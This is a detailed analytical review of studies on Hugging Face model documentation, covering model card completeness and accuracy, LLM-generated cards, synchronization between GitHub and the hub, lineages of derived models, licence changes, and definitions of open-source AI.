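On Hugging Face, a model card should describe what the model is for, what data it learned from and where it fails. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed the card as a short document that describes a model's intended uses and reports its test results separately for different groups of people. It called for separate results because an average can hide a serious failure. A program that detects smiles, one of the paper's two examples, could be right 95% of the time overall but much less often for older faces.

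*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine proposed sections of a model card: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that may affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The model details include a date and a version, so each card would describe one version of a model.

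Developers adopted the name "model card" more readily than the proposed contents. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, sorted the contents of the cards for 48 popular and unusually well-documented models into the proposed sections. Of the 48 cards, 44 gave no results for combinations of groups, such as older women, and 18 gave no date for the model.

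### Cards with headings and no content

A complete model card can still be inaccurate or out of date. Most studies measure only whether a card exists and is complete, because a script can check for a file and its headings. Researchers have to run the model to check the card's accuracy, and compare the card's history with that of the weights to check whether it is current.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found in *What's documented in AI?* that 43% of the hub's 74,970 model repositories had a card in October 2022. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) downloaded the README files of the whole hub for *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* and found that the share was 67% by December 2025. Users come across undocumented models less often than these shares suggest, because models with cards are downloaded more and received 90.5% of downloads in 2022.

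The rise since 2022 is poor evidence that developers write more, because some training programs automatically create a card with the headings of Hugging Face's template and placeholders such as "More information needed" under them. In *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024) examined 456,545 usable models from June 2024 and found a heading for risks or limitations in 21.6% of them. After they removed the placeholders, only 2.2% had any text about risks.

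Earlier studies did not separate headings from text in this way:

| Study | Data from | Models covered | Share with a section on risks or limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 with a card | 17.4% (by keyword) |
| Schölzel (2024), in *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* | September 2023 | those with at least three likes | 15–20% of cards (by heading) |
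| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 456,545 usable models | 21.6% by heading, 2.2% by text |

The first two figures probably include many placeholders. Bajcsy and Keyrouz's word counts also suggest that placeholders are widespread. Excluding common words such as "the", the four most frequent words in 1.58 million cards were "information", "needed", "model" and "optional".

How complete model cards appear also depends heavily on which cards a study includes. Chakraborti and colleagues found test results for 15.9% of models, while *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of the 100 cards it examined, a difference too large to be explained by 18 months of improvement in documentation.

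### Accuracy and upkeep

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), one of the few tests of model cards' accuracy, compared the scores in the cards with the models' actual performance and concluded that 88% of authors had overstated their scores. This is better evidence that a card's score may not carry over to a user's own data than that most developers misreport their results. A model that scores 92% on film reviews may score 80% on product reviews, and both figures can be correct. The study also suggests that many developers test their models on too narrow a range of data.

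There is even less evidence on whether cards are current. In a preliminary analysis without published figures, Schölzel extracted the text of each card at every commit and found that developers rarely updated a card after first completing it. This seems to conflict with the finding by Castaño and colleagues that 40% of commits made after a gap of more than a week changed the documentation. Both can be right, because the 40% figure covers only models with at least ten commits and counts a corrected link or a new search label as a documentation change.

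An old card is a problem only if the model has changed. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) warned that developers can keep improving a model until the documentation no longer describes it. Suppose the March card for heron-7b gave a test score of 71%. When the developer replaced the weights in June, that score would have stayed on the page and appeared to apply to the new weights, which nobody had tested. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

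Developers could prevent much of this confusion by stating which revision they tested. A card can give the SHA-256 hash of the weight file or the identifier of an earlier commit with the same weights, but not the identifier of its own commit, because adding that identifier would change it.

### Test results and risks

Chakraborti and colleagues also asked whether developers who report test results are more likely to document risks. They narrowed their sample to 7,092 models with public training data and a known size. (The abstract of the 2024 preprint gives 7,903 and that of the published version, *Responsible AI in the OSS*, gives 7,902, apparently because two digits were swapped.) About 23% of these models had test results in their cards and 8% had text about risks.

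The team used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic of a model changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. The odds of documenting risks were about 2.5 times as high for models with test results as for models without them. For example, if 6% of models without results documented their risks, about 14% of models with results would.

This link more likely exists because some developers fill in the whole card and others barely start it than because testing makes developers think about risks. Models whose cards reported carbon emissions also had almost nine times the odds of documenting risks, even though measuring electricity use reveals nothing about a model's biases.

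The team then looked at 789 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by their average score on six tests. The more accurate models had worse documentation, and each increase of one standard deviation in accuracy went with 53% lower odds of documenting risks. The ranking depended only on test scores, so developers could not raise a model's place by describing its faults.

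The size of this effect is very uncertain because the regression had 24 variables and only about 69 of the leaderboard models (8.7%) documented any risks. Some highly ranked models may also have been modified copies whose developers relied on the original model's card to cover the risks. The team describes the high-scoring models as less accountable, but it measured only what was in their cards, and a developer may have tested for risks and published the results in a paper.

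### Do longer cards make models popular?

Popular models tend to have longer cards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared the top 10% of 66,909 models with the bottom 80%, using data from 28 February 2026. When models were ranked by downloads, the median card had 451 words in the top group and 234 in the bottom group. When they were ranked by likes, the medians were 483 and 240. But the groups overlap a lot. If one card were picked at random from each download group, the popular model's card would be longer only about 65% of the time.

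The 66,909 models are 2.5% of the 2.67 million on the hub at the time. The team left out models less than 180 days old, which had had little time to attract users, and repositories smaller than 300 MiB, which often contained no model. That size limit also excludes many adapters and small models, although small models receive most of the hub's downloads. The team then left out models with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of those remaining. Even the "unpopular" models in the study therefore have more likes than most models on the hub.

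Wu and colleagues state that their results are not causal. Famous laboratories have the resources to write thorough cards and would attract users without them, and popular models attract questions that developers may answer in the card. Length is also a poor measure of what a card contains, since a long card can consist mostly of installation instructions. Of the 18 popular cards the team read, 12 discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse.

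Schölzel's analysis removes one of these problems by comparing each repository with itself over time, so a permanent difference such as a famous owner can't explain the result. Adding a section on risks was associated with about 20 more likes. But as Schölzel points out, developers have a reason to write more when their model is becoming popular, so the likes may have come first.

Liang and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether more detailed model cards increase downloads. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards did not change. For 16 of the models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. For the other 26,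 which got their cards a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group.

The team suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but this is doubtful because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the comparison models too. Together, the two batches do not establish whether a better card attracts users.

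Bajcsy and Keyrouz used another method and found at most a weak link between what cards say and how often models are downloaded. They compared the words in cards with those in a draft documentation standard, then correlated the overlap with downloads. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33 in two mixed samples and essentially zero (−0.04) among the 39 most popular models. The first sample had only 16 cards, so its 0.31 could easily be chance.

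None of this is a reason to write short cards. When someone reads about a model's limitations and decides not to use it, the card has helped them, even though the model gets fewer downloads.

### What producers and consumers want

Surveys can reveal why developers leave model cards unfinished, which the files can't show. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face (producers) and 95 who use such models in software on GitHub (consumers). About 7% of the producers and 5% of the consumers they emailed in April and May 2026 answered, so people with strong views on documentation may be overrepresented.

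Only 22% of producers reported that they fully document 81–100% of their models, and 46% do so for no more than about two fifths. These are the producers' own estimates of completeness, and people rarely underestimate their own diligence. The main reasons they gave were:

| Obstacle to complete documentation | Producers who face it always or often |
|---|---|
| Time pressure | 64.1% |
| Technical complexity | 38.5% |
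| No clear standard for what to include | 28.2% |
| Little demand for detailed documentation | 28.2% |
| Proprietary datasets | 12.8% |
| Competitive concerns | 12.8% |

Secrecy thus seems to matter much less than time, at least among people willing to answer a survey about documentation.

Consumers want details, though more than a quarter of producers often see little demand for them. When asked for their three main worries about reusing a model, 42% of consumers chose performance that doesn't match the claims, and 32% chose incomplete or unclear documentation, compared with 18% of producers. Consumers who can't find something in the card search GitHub and papers, ask other users or run small tests. If that fails, many choose a different model, and the producer may never learn why.

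Producers and consumers also expect information in different places. For training settings, 67.5% of producers use the README, while 42% of consumers look for a separate configuration file. For test results, 65% of producers use the README, while 37.7% of consumers look in the model card. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 16 of 20 kinds of information, and Ajibode and colleagues conclude that information is often misplaced rather than missing.

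Some of this disagreement is probably only about terminology. On Hugging Face the README is the model card, so a producer who answers "README" and a consumer who answers "model card" may have the same file in mind. The disagreement over training settings is more likely to be real, because a configuration file is separate from the README and a program can read it directly.

Both producers and consumers of models find it difficult to trace a model's origins. Only 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of consumers had traced a model beyond its immediate parent. The most common obstacles were information scattered across several sites and base models that their creators had not documented.

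Producers and consumers prefer different remedies. Producers' top three choices were a standard for model names, mandatory semantic versioning and a diagram of how models descend from one another. Consumers chose a mandatory model card template, a requirement to disclose the models and data behind a model, and a standard for names. Each group mostly chose what would save it work. For example, consistent names help producers find earlier weights, and a mandatory card saves consumers from searching several websites.

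Producers were more likely than consumers to expect resistance to more formal schemes. Among producers, 60% thought others would resist a compulsory SPDX 3.0 AI Profile, a standard format for listing what went into an AI system, compared with 35% of consumers. For a rule that all versions of a model share one repository, the figures were 42% and 26%.

### Would a mandatory template help?

Hugging Face could easily require developers to complete its existing template before publishing a model, but it could check only that each section contains text. One consumer in the survey argued for this requirement as a small step that would at least guarantee that cards state the source of the data, the intended use and the limitations. In June 2024, roughly nine in ten models with a risk heading had only a placeholder under it. If the template were mandatory, a developer short of time could just as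 easily write "This model may make mistakes", which is no more useful than a placeholder and harder for a script to detect.

A shorter list of specific questions would probably work better. A hub could ask for the hash of the tested weights, the name of each test dataset and the date of the test, and could check some of the answers automatically. For risks, it could accept "not tested", which is clearer than "More information needed" because the latter could mean that the developer found no problems, didn't look or hasn't finished writing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that cards concentrate on how developers built a model and help too little with evaluating and using it, so a short list should favour questions about evaluation and use.

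The duty would also have to depend on how much people use a model. Individuals contributed about 88% of the usable models in Chakraborti and colleagues' data, but Hugging Face's guidance divides the work on a card among a developer, a specialist in social effects and a project manager. A student who uploads a course exercise has no such team. Each card in Liang and colleagues' experiment took about 40 minutes to write. At that rate, cards for the 2,500 or so models that arrive on the hub each day would take nearly 1,700 hours, mostly for models that hardly anyone will download. Cards for the 44,000 models that receive 99% of downloads would take about 29,000 hours, which 17 people could finish in a year. They would still have to get any information that isn't public from the developers.

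A gentler option is to remind developers to document a model while they are still writing its code. DocML, the tool in *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation*, does this by showing them the sections of the card, with good cards as examples. This seems sensible, since developers who have just chosen a dataset remember why they chose it, but it helps less when they are short of time.

Templates can go out of date. The 2018 proposal had no section on how to run a model, but all 48 cards in Toma and colleagues' sample explained this, and the team's template now includes a section for it. Bajcsy and Keyrouz want to make such updates routine by regularly comparing a draft standard with the words that developers use. That could reveal new needs quickly, but if the most common words in cards come from unfilled fields in an old template, the new template would be based on those fields. Current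 practice is also a bad guide to what developers should add, because the sections they skip most often would look the least important.

The comparison almost certainly contains a processing error. It lists "base", "number" and "vocabulary" among 28 words that never occur in 1.58 million cards, but many cards name a base model. Bajcsy and Keyrouz themselves want people to review each proposed change.

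### Cards written by language models

If lack of time is the main obstacle to good model cards, language models might help, but early attempts to use them went badly. The models tested in *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) often gave answers from memory that were not in the source papers, and named datasets that did not exist. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) produced longer cards than people had written, but these could still contain made-up details.

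Toma and colleagues tried two tasks with Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini only had to move the text of the 48 existing cards into a standard template. The median card kept about 94% of its information, but roughly 10% of all sections contained something invented or misread. The sections on intended users and ethical considerations were much worse, each with such errors in 15 of the 48 cards. For one DeepSeek model, Gemini added broad claims about safety practices that weren't in the original card and that a reader would have taken for the developer's own statements.

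In the second task, Gemini wrote new cards from the papers and the smaller files in each repository, without seeing the old card. The team counted 26 of the 48 cards (54%) as entirely correct, and most of the others had one faulty section. Language models made these judgments, and the team did not check them by hand. One of the two main judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the cards. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they still couldn't report information that is missing from the files.

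The sections that Gemini left empty, as instructed when it lacked information, show where generation helps:

| Section | Empty in the developers' cards | Empty in the generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation of the training data | 20 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Hardware needed to load the model | 30 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Training datasets | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| Caveats | 3 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| How to use the model | 0 of 48 | 9 of 48 |

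For the first two sections, Gemini found facts in papers and technical files that the developers had left out of their cards, so users don't have to search for them. For the other three, the developers had evidently included information in their cards that they hadn't recorded anywhere else. A generated card can therefore make scattered information easier to find, but it can't supply information that only the developer has.

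The sample also favoured the method. Every model was popular and already had a card of at least 1,000 words, and papers were by far the most useful input. A typical undocumented model on the hub has a few weight files, a configuration and no paper. Its generated card would contain the model's dimensions and a lot of "Insufficient information" or, with looser instructions, general remarks about bias that fit any language model. Those remarks would appear as an improvement in a study that counts completed headings.

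AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a model's components, data and licences, show a similar pattern. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined about 97,500 generated bills and found that they had all the required structure but little of the information specific to AI, such as datasets and limitations.

Software can add new information to a model card when it measures something. In 2022, about 85% of the environmental sections in cards came from Hugging Face's training tools, which recorded a model's carbon emissions and wrote them into its card. Few developers would have worked out the figure themselves. A hub could do the same with test scores by running a fixed set of tests whenever the weights change and adding the results to the card, along with the hash of the tested file.

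Automatically rewriting an old card after each commit, without new tests, could make it look current. Among other errors, Gemini wrote in its card for OpenAI's speech recogniser whisper-large-v3 that the model splits sound into 80 frequency bands, citing the Whisper paper. The repository's configuration file gives 128. OpenAI published the paper before it released this version of the model.

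## How changes pass between linked repositories

Developers of open models usually keep their training code on GitHub and upload the finished weights to the hub. Other people then publish compressed, retrained or merged versions of those weights in their own repositories. A correction may therefore have to pass from GitHub to the hub, and then from the base model to each model derived from it. Each repository has its own history, so a person or a script has to copy the correction at every step.

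### From GitHub to the hub

Many changes on GitHub, such as tidying the training scripts, don't need to be copied to the hub because they don't affect the files that users download. A corrected tokenizer file does affect users, and copying it takes a minute. Corrections to the training code take much more work, because the published weights came from the old code and the developer has to train the model again.

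Changes that pass between linked repositories can be hard to follow from outside. In March 2020, the developers of AraBERT, an Arabic language model, replaced a fixed number of training steps in their GitHub code with a variable, which could change how long the model trained. A new weight file appeared on Hugging Face in July, but nothing there shows whether it was trained with the corrected code. This example comes from *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of activity on GitHub and Hugging Face.

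The team searched the 726,094 models on the hub in June 2024 for language models with at least 10,000 downloads and training code on GitHub. They ended up with 904 models, or variants, belonging to 325 GitHub repositories. They call variants that share a repository a family. These models are well known, so their upkeep is probably better organised than that of a typical upload.

The team collected the commits in October 2024, divided each family's history into two-week periods, and noted which periods had commits on GitHub, on the hub or on both. They described the results along three dimensions:

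- **Lag** is the order in which activity starts. 56% of families started on GitHub, 20.9% on the hub, and 23.1% on both within the same two weeks.
- **Synchronization type** is how far the active periods on the two sites overlap: completely, partly or not at all. A fourth type covers variants that change together on the hub but out of step with GitHub.
- **Intensity** is how often commits occur: rarely, in irregular bursts or frequently.

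Combining type and intensity gave eight patterns. The last column shows the average time before a family that had been active on one site became active on the other.

| Pattern | Meaning | Share of families | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | regular commits on both sites in the same periods | 2.5% | 0.9 |
| Intermittent | irregular commits over five or more periods, always overlapping | about 18% together with sporadic disjoint | 1.2 |
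| Rare | two or three active periods on one site, always overlapping | 14.2% | – |
| Dense partial | one scattered phase and one closely aligned phase | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| Disperse | some overlap, but one site often continues after the other slows down | 39.4% | about 19 |
| Sparse | a few short periods of activity, far apart, with some overlap | 15.4% | 27.0 |
| Rare disjoint | very few active periods on one site, with no overlap | about 9% | 109.4 |
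| Sporadic disjoint | bursts on each site, with no overlap | see intermittent | 127.4 |

In the most common pattern, called "disperse", work typically starts on GitHub and slows there while commits on the hub continue, as with Meta's Llama family.

In families that started on GitHub, changes there took an average of 15.82 days to reach the hub, which is the study's best-known figure. Families that started on the hub took an average of 22.35 days to turn to GitHub, and those that started on both took an average of 9.32 days to switch.

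These figures don't measure how long a particular correction takes to pass from one repository to the other, because the team compared the dates of commits, not their contents. Suppose the developer of heron-7b fixes the tokenizer on GitHub on 1 April and corrects a citation in the hub's model card on 4 April. By this method, the hub followed GitHub after three days, even though hub users still have the faulty tokenizer.

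Overlap can also arise by chance. If a GitHub repository has commits in 90% of two-week periods, three hub commits at unrelated times have a 73% chance (0.9³) of all falling in active periods. The family would then count as completely synchronized, even if the people working on the two sites never spoke. GitHub had far more commits than the hub in this sample, so such coincidences are probably common.

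The team also found that older families were less synchronized. The disperse pattern accounted for 15.5% of the youngest families and 60% of the oldest. Coordination may fade over time, but a young family with two active periods has also had little chance to fall out of sync. The ages are doubtful because, as *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* explains, the hub began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave that date to every older model. This probably explains why the synchronization study lists one of Google's BERT models as arriving on the hub in 2022, three years after its release on GitHub.

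The study's finding that larger teams are less synchronized is hard to reconcile with its median contributor counts. Families with the frequent pattern had a median of 48.5 contributors on GitHub, and those with the disperse pattern had a median of five.

Only a small part of the study looks at whether fixes reached the hub. The team read 80 commits that mentioned words such as "tokenizer" or "weights" and came from periods when GitHub was active but the hub had been inactive for at least three months. Most of these commits didn't need copying to the hub. Ajibode and colleagues list several that they think did, including two tokenizer fixes in FastChat, chat software from LMSYS, which also makes the Vicuna models. But one is titled "fix tokenizer of chatglm2", and ChatGLM2 is another developer's model, so that fix may have belonged only in FastChat's code. Comparing the tokenizer files on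 both sites before and after each fix would settle such cases.

The team suggests software that rebuilds the hub model whenever the training code changes. That makes sense for a tokenizer file, but few developers could afford to retrain a large model after every correction. They also suggest recording on the hub which GitHub commit produced the weights, which takes almost no work and would have resolved the question about AraBERT.

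### From a base model to its copies

In the heron-7b example, the first upload had a tokenizer that left out the marker at the start of each text, and the developer corrected it on 10 March. Suppose four people had built on the model the day before:

| Model from 9 March | What its users get after 10 March | What its owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy with a separate tokenizer file | the old tokenizer | copy the corrected file |
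| Compressed copy in a single GGUF file | the old tokenizer, inside the file | make the file again |
| Adapter that loads heron-7b by name | the corrected tokenizer, with an adapter trained on the faulty one | test the combination and perhaps retrain |
| Fully retrained model | the old tokenizer, with weights adapted to it | test before changing anything |

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. One GGUF file can hold a model's weights, tokenizer and chat template.

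The two compressed copies can simply adopt the correction, because the original weights were trained with the marker and compression doesn't teach the model anything new. The fully retrained model, however, was last trained on texts without the marker, so adding it now might improve its answers or make them worse. The adapter's users get this untested combination automatically unless they pinned heron-7b to the earlier revision. Copying every correction from the base model is therefore a poor general rule, though a derived model's owner should at least find out about each one.

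Users can't easily tell whether a copy has the fault. The `base_model` field gives the name `example-lab/heron-7b` but not the revision. The upload date doesn't show the revision either, because someone who uploads a copy on 12 March may have downloaded the original on 9 March. If the tokenizer is a separate file, a user can compare its hash with the hashes of the old and new originals. With a GGUF file, the user has to extract the tokenizer settings or test how the model processes a short text. A line in the card such as "made from revision 1f0c9ae" would make these checks unnecessary.

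A fault can also pass through several generations of models. Somebody may merge the retrained model with another one, and somebody else may compress the result. The owner of the compressed model may never have heard of heron-7b. Nobody seems to have counted how many derived models still have a fault that the base model's developer has corrected.

### Software that runs the model

A weight file contains numbers but not the code that uses them to generate text. Each program that loads the file supplies its own code, so the same weights can give different answers in two programs, or in two versions of one program.

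A program that runs a model can produce different results from the developer's own software. Before the calculation, it may split the text into tokens or apply the chat template differently. During the calculation, a mistake in the code for one model design, such as a wrong scaling of word positions, can spoil the results.

After the calculation, the program has to choose a token. The model gives each candidate token a score, and the program converts the scores into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

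p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all candidates. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the program picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. If one program reads the developer's recommended temperature from `generation_config.json` and another uses its own default, users will see different behaviour from the same files.

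The software that loads models changes quickly. One update of localLLM, a package for running models from the programming language R, moved from llama.cpp build b8766 to b11869. The update brought in about 3,100 commits made between April and October 2026 and added support for 38 model designs. A researcher who pinned a model in April and updated the package in October would run the same weights on a program with half a year of changes. Most of those changes probably don't affect any one model, but the researcher can't tell from the build number which ones do.

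llama.cpp's developers have been replacing build numbers with semantic versions. The commit message of llama.cpp's *ggml : introduce semantic versioning* explains that build numbers make changes and releases difficult to track for other projects that use ggml, the library that does llama.cpp's calculations. Under the new procedure, the person preparing a release decides whether it is major, minor or patch. A script then raises the number and creates a tag.

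Another commit, llama.cpp's *semver*, applies the same idea to libllama, the part of llama.cpp that other programs call. It replaces version numbers of the form 0.0.build with separate major and minor numbers, and adds an automatic compatibility check based on a saved list of libllama's 233 public functions. Removing a function may break programs that rely on it, and the check can warn the developers before they publish the release.

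This kind of check can't detect a change in a model's answers. A developer could correct how word positions are calculated, which would change the output for every long document without renaming any of the 233 functions. The version number would help users tell whether existing code still runs, but those who need stable answers have to record the exact version and repeat their own test prompts after each update.

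ggml.ai, the company behind llama.cpp, joined Hugging Face in February 2026, as Willison (2026), in *20th February 2026*, reported. The largest hub and one of the main programs for running its models are now in the same hands. Hugging Face could use this to run a fixed set of prompts on popular models with each new llama.cpp release and show any differences on the models' pages.

### Family trees

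To warn the owners of derived models about a fault, someone must first identify those models. The hub's metadata identifies some of them. When a developer names a base model, the hub adds a label such as `base_model:finetune:` followed by the base model's name. There are separate labels for further training, compression, adapters and merges. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* collected these labels for 1.86 million models and used them to link base models to the models derived from them.

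The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models. The original has 18 children, five retrained and 13 compressed. Only two of the 18, both retrained, have children of their own, but the tree still reaches five generations. Some other trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

The accuracy of the trees depends on the labels. A model whose owner named no parent looks like an original, and even when the owner did name one, the label doesn't show which revision they used. Different sizes of one model also count as unrelated if their developer uploaded each as a separate base model, as with the 0.5-billion-parameter and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5, which are in different trees.

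One study compared the metadata of related models, much as a biologist might compare genes. Related models were more alike than random pairs, but models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If each model inherited its parent's traits with a few random changes, it would resemble its parent more than its siblings. The study concludes that changes tend to go in the same direction, because of market pressure or developers' habits.

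Some of this similarity may come from training programs, which add the same labels to every model they produce. In the data for the 2026 study of missing metadata, about 38,000 derived models had the label `generated_from_trainer` when their parents did not. Two siblings can share that label because their owners used the same training program, even if the models have little else in common.

### Licences, languages and tasks

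Parent and child had different licences in about 48,000 of 320,065 links (14.98%). For each pair of licences, the team checked which direction of change was more common, then looked for the order of the 20 most common licences that fitted as many of these directions as possible. The best order fitted 132 of 140 directions and 84% of the individual changes.

The first eight licences in that order, including those of Google's Gemma and most of Meta's Llama models, all restrict how people may use the model, while most of the last eight, including Apache 2.0, don't. Licences thus tend to become more permissive from parent to child, even though the owner of a derived model usually can't relax the original developer's terms. The Gemma licence in the study requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the Gemma agreement. Writing "MIT" in the metadata doesn't remove that duty, but a company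 that checks only the licence field won't find out about it.

The team suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. This may be true of some developers, but others may never have compared the two licences, or may have left a template's default value in place. The metadata doesn't show which explanation applies. Not every licence change is a violation, since a permissive licence often lets people publish modified versions under other terms.

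The declared task also differed in 23% of links, for example when somebody turned a general language model into a classifier. Derived models list fewer languages than their parents, and the lists shift strongly towards English. But an owner who trained and tested a model only in English may list only English, even if it still answers reasonably well in Spanish, so a shorter list doesn't prove that the model has lost the other languages.

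### Why the cards get shorter

A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of about 5,000 characters. This implies averages of about 10,000 characters for parents and 5,000 for children, compared with 3,576 for the whole collection.

Parents' cards probably look so long because the comparison counts a parent once for every child. If a famous base model has a 20,000-character card and 1,000 children, the average includes that card 1,000 times. The drop of 5,000 characters may therefore mostly reflect the difference between a few popular, well-documented models and their children.

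The team attributes this to developers' preference for brief documentation and tools that write it for them. About 30% of derived models have cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appear in the cards of retrained models and adapters but not in those of merges or compressed copies, so they probably come from particular training programs.

The card for a compressed copy can be short if it links to the original model's card for details about training data. It should give the original's revision, the compression method and any new test results. The link can fail if the original's owner deletes the repository, and it can mislead readers if the owner rewrites the card for newer weights. Linking to the original's card at a fixed revision solves the second problem.

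### Filling in missing metadata

In their 2026 study of 317,133 language models, Ajibode and colleagues found that more than half had no label for how their owners had made them, and about 60% had no licence. They tried to fill these gaps with SemFin (semantic fingerprinting), a method that uses data from January 2025.

SemFin uses the repository's labels and the names of the settings in `config.json`, but not the settings' values. For instance, a setting called `quantization_config.bits` suggests a compressed model, and `problem_type` often appears when somebody has trained a model to classify text. SemFin turns each model into a list of such features and gives it to a program that combines hundreds of small decision trees. The team removed features that exactly matched an answer, so that the program couldn't predict "translation" just by copying it from a label.

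They compared SemFin with two simpler methods that take a vote among a model's relatives. One asks up to five of the nearest labelled models in the family tree, and the other asks the siblings. The test used 16,579 models with all five fields filled in, and hid the answers:

| Field | SemFin | Better vote, where it gave an answer | Better vote, counting no answer as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model type | 97.7% | 98.2% | 90.9% |
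| Software library | 94.5% | 95.0% | 87.4% |
| Task | 91.3% | 82.1% | 69.7% |
| How the owner made it | 83.2% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| Licence | 74.2% | 67.6% | 62.6% |

SemFin is clearly better for tasks and methods. For model type and library, the votes are slightly more accurate when they produce a value, because children rarely differ from their parents in these fields. SemFin always produces a value, which the team counts as an advantage, but this is debatable for licences because a blank field is safer than a wrong entry that somebody relies on.

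SemFin may be less accurate on models with real gaps, because owners who filled in all five fields probably also added more labels for it to use. The correct answers for how owners made their models are uncertain, because the team took them from keywords such as "4bit" in names, labels and cards. SemFin also needs a configuration file, which 38% of the models with a declared task lacked.

Licences are the hardest field to predict and the one where errors matter most. In tests on the training data, SemFin got 79% of licences right overall, but only 57% when every type of licence counted equally. It evidently does worse on rare licences, some of which have unusual conditions that users need to know about. Also, if a developer published a model without a licence, a prediction of "Apache 2.0" doesn't give anyone the right to use it under those terms.

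With these predictions, the team could trace more chains of models in full. The number of chains with a known method at every step rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and the number with a known licence at every step rose from 60,965 to 131,356. The abstract describes these as increases of 75.9% and 53.6%, but those figures are the new chains' shares of the final totals. The first number more than quadrupled and the second more than doubled. SemFin labelled links that the team already had and didn't discover any new parents. It relied partly on a setting that records which model the owner loaded before training. In rockchatbot, for example, this setting contains `microsoft/DialoGPT-small`.

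After SemFin filled the gaps, the share of distinct licence sequences with a conflict rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. The most common conflict was a change from non-commercial to commercial terms. The 36.8% is a share of 419 distinct sequences, and a conflicting sequence that occurs once counts as much as a harmless one that occurs 40,000 times. The figure therefore doesn't show how many models break their parents' terms.

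Errors also compound along a chain of models. If SemFin predicts the licences of two linked models and its errors are independent, both predictions are right only about 55% of the time (0.742²). An apparent conflict is therefore poor evidence of a violation, but it is a reason to read both licences and ask the owners. Wrong predictions of the method and the task do less harm, so the hub could show these during upload and let the developer confirm or correct them.

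## What traceable versions add to the transparency of open-weight models

People call a model transparent for at least three different reasons. Anyone may be able to download its files (access). Its developer may have explained how they made and tested it (disclosure). Or outsiders may be able to tell exactly which version somebody tested, sold or used on a given day (traceability). A model can have any one of these without the other two:

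- **Access only.** Somebody uploads weights with an empty model card, replaces them twice and squashes the history each time. Anyone can download the current files, but nobody can find out what data went into them or whether they are the same files as last month.
- **Disclosure only.** A company describes its training data and costs in detail but offers the model only through its own servers, under a name whose contents it can change.
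- **Traceability only.** A company sells a model to hospitals as a file, keeps the training secret and publishes the SHA-256 hash of each version. A hospital can check that it has the version an outside laboratory tested. The public can't download the model, and the hospital doesn't know how the company made it.

A public hub is designed to provide access to models, and its use of Git also provides a good deal of traceability. Disclosure depends on the developer. Most arguments about what "open" should mean have been about access and disclosure.

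### Definitions of openness

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source software, has also defined open source AI. Users must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must therefore release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

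Data information is a description of the training data, not the data itself. It has to cover all the data, including any that the developer can't share, and explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer also has to list the data that others can get, whether free or for a fee. In its commentary *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the OSI says a stricter rule would limit open source AI to a tiny niche of models trainable only on open data. Zaitsev, a critic quoted in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, replies that a model whose training data isn't freely available to everyone is not the same as open source. The OSI's rule seems more practical, since nobody can publish hospital records, but outsiders have to take the description of private data largely on trust.

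Prominent developers don't meet even the looser rule. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe the OSI asks for. Mozilla's page prints the ten points of the OSI's older definition for ordinary software, which has no rule about training data, so the finding is best read as one about data and not as a full check against the AI definition. Full release is possible, as Mozilla's introduction shows by describing a Swiss public consortium that published a national model's weights, data and training code.

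A permissive licence lets people modify a model's weights but gives no information about how the developer produced them. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the OSI points out that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have OSI-approved licences, but that this doesn't make them open source AI.

The OSI's definition doesn't require a version history either, so a complete data description can end up next to newer weights that it doesn't describe.

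### How much open developers disclose

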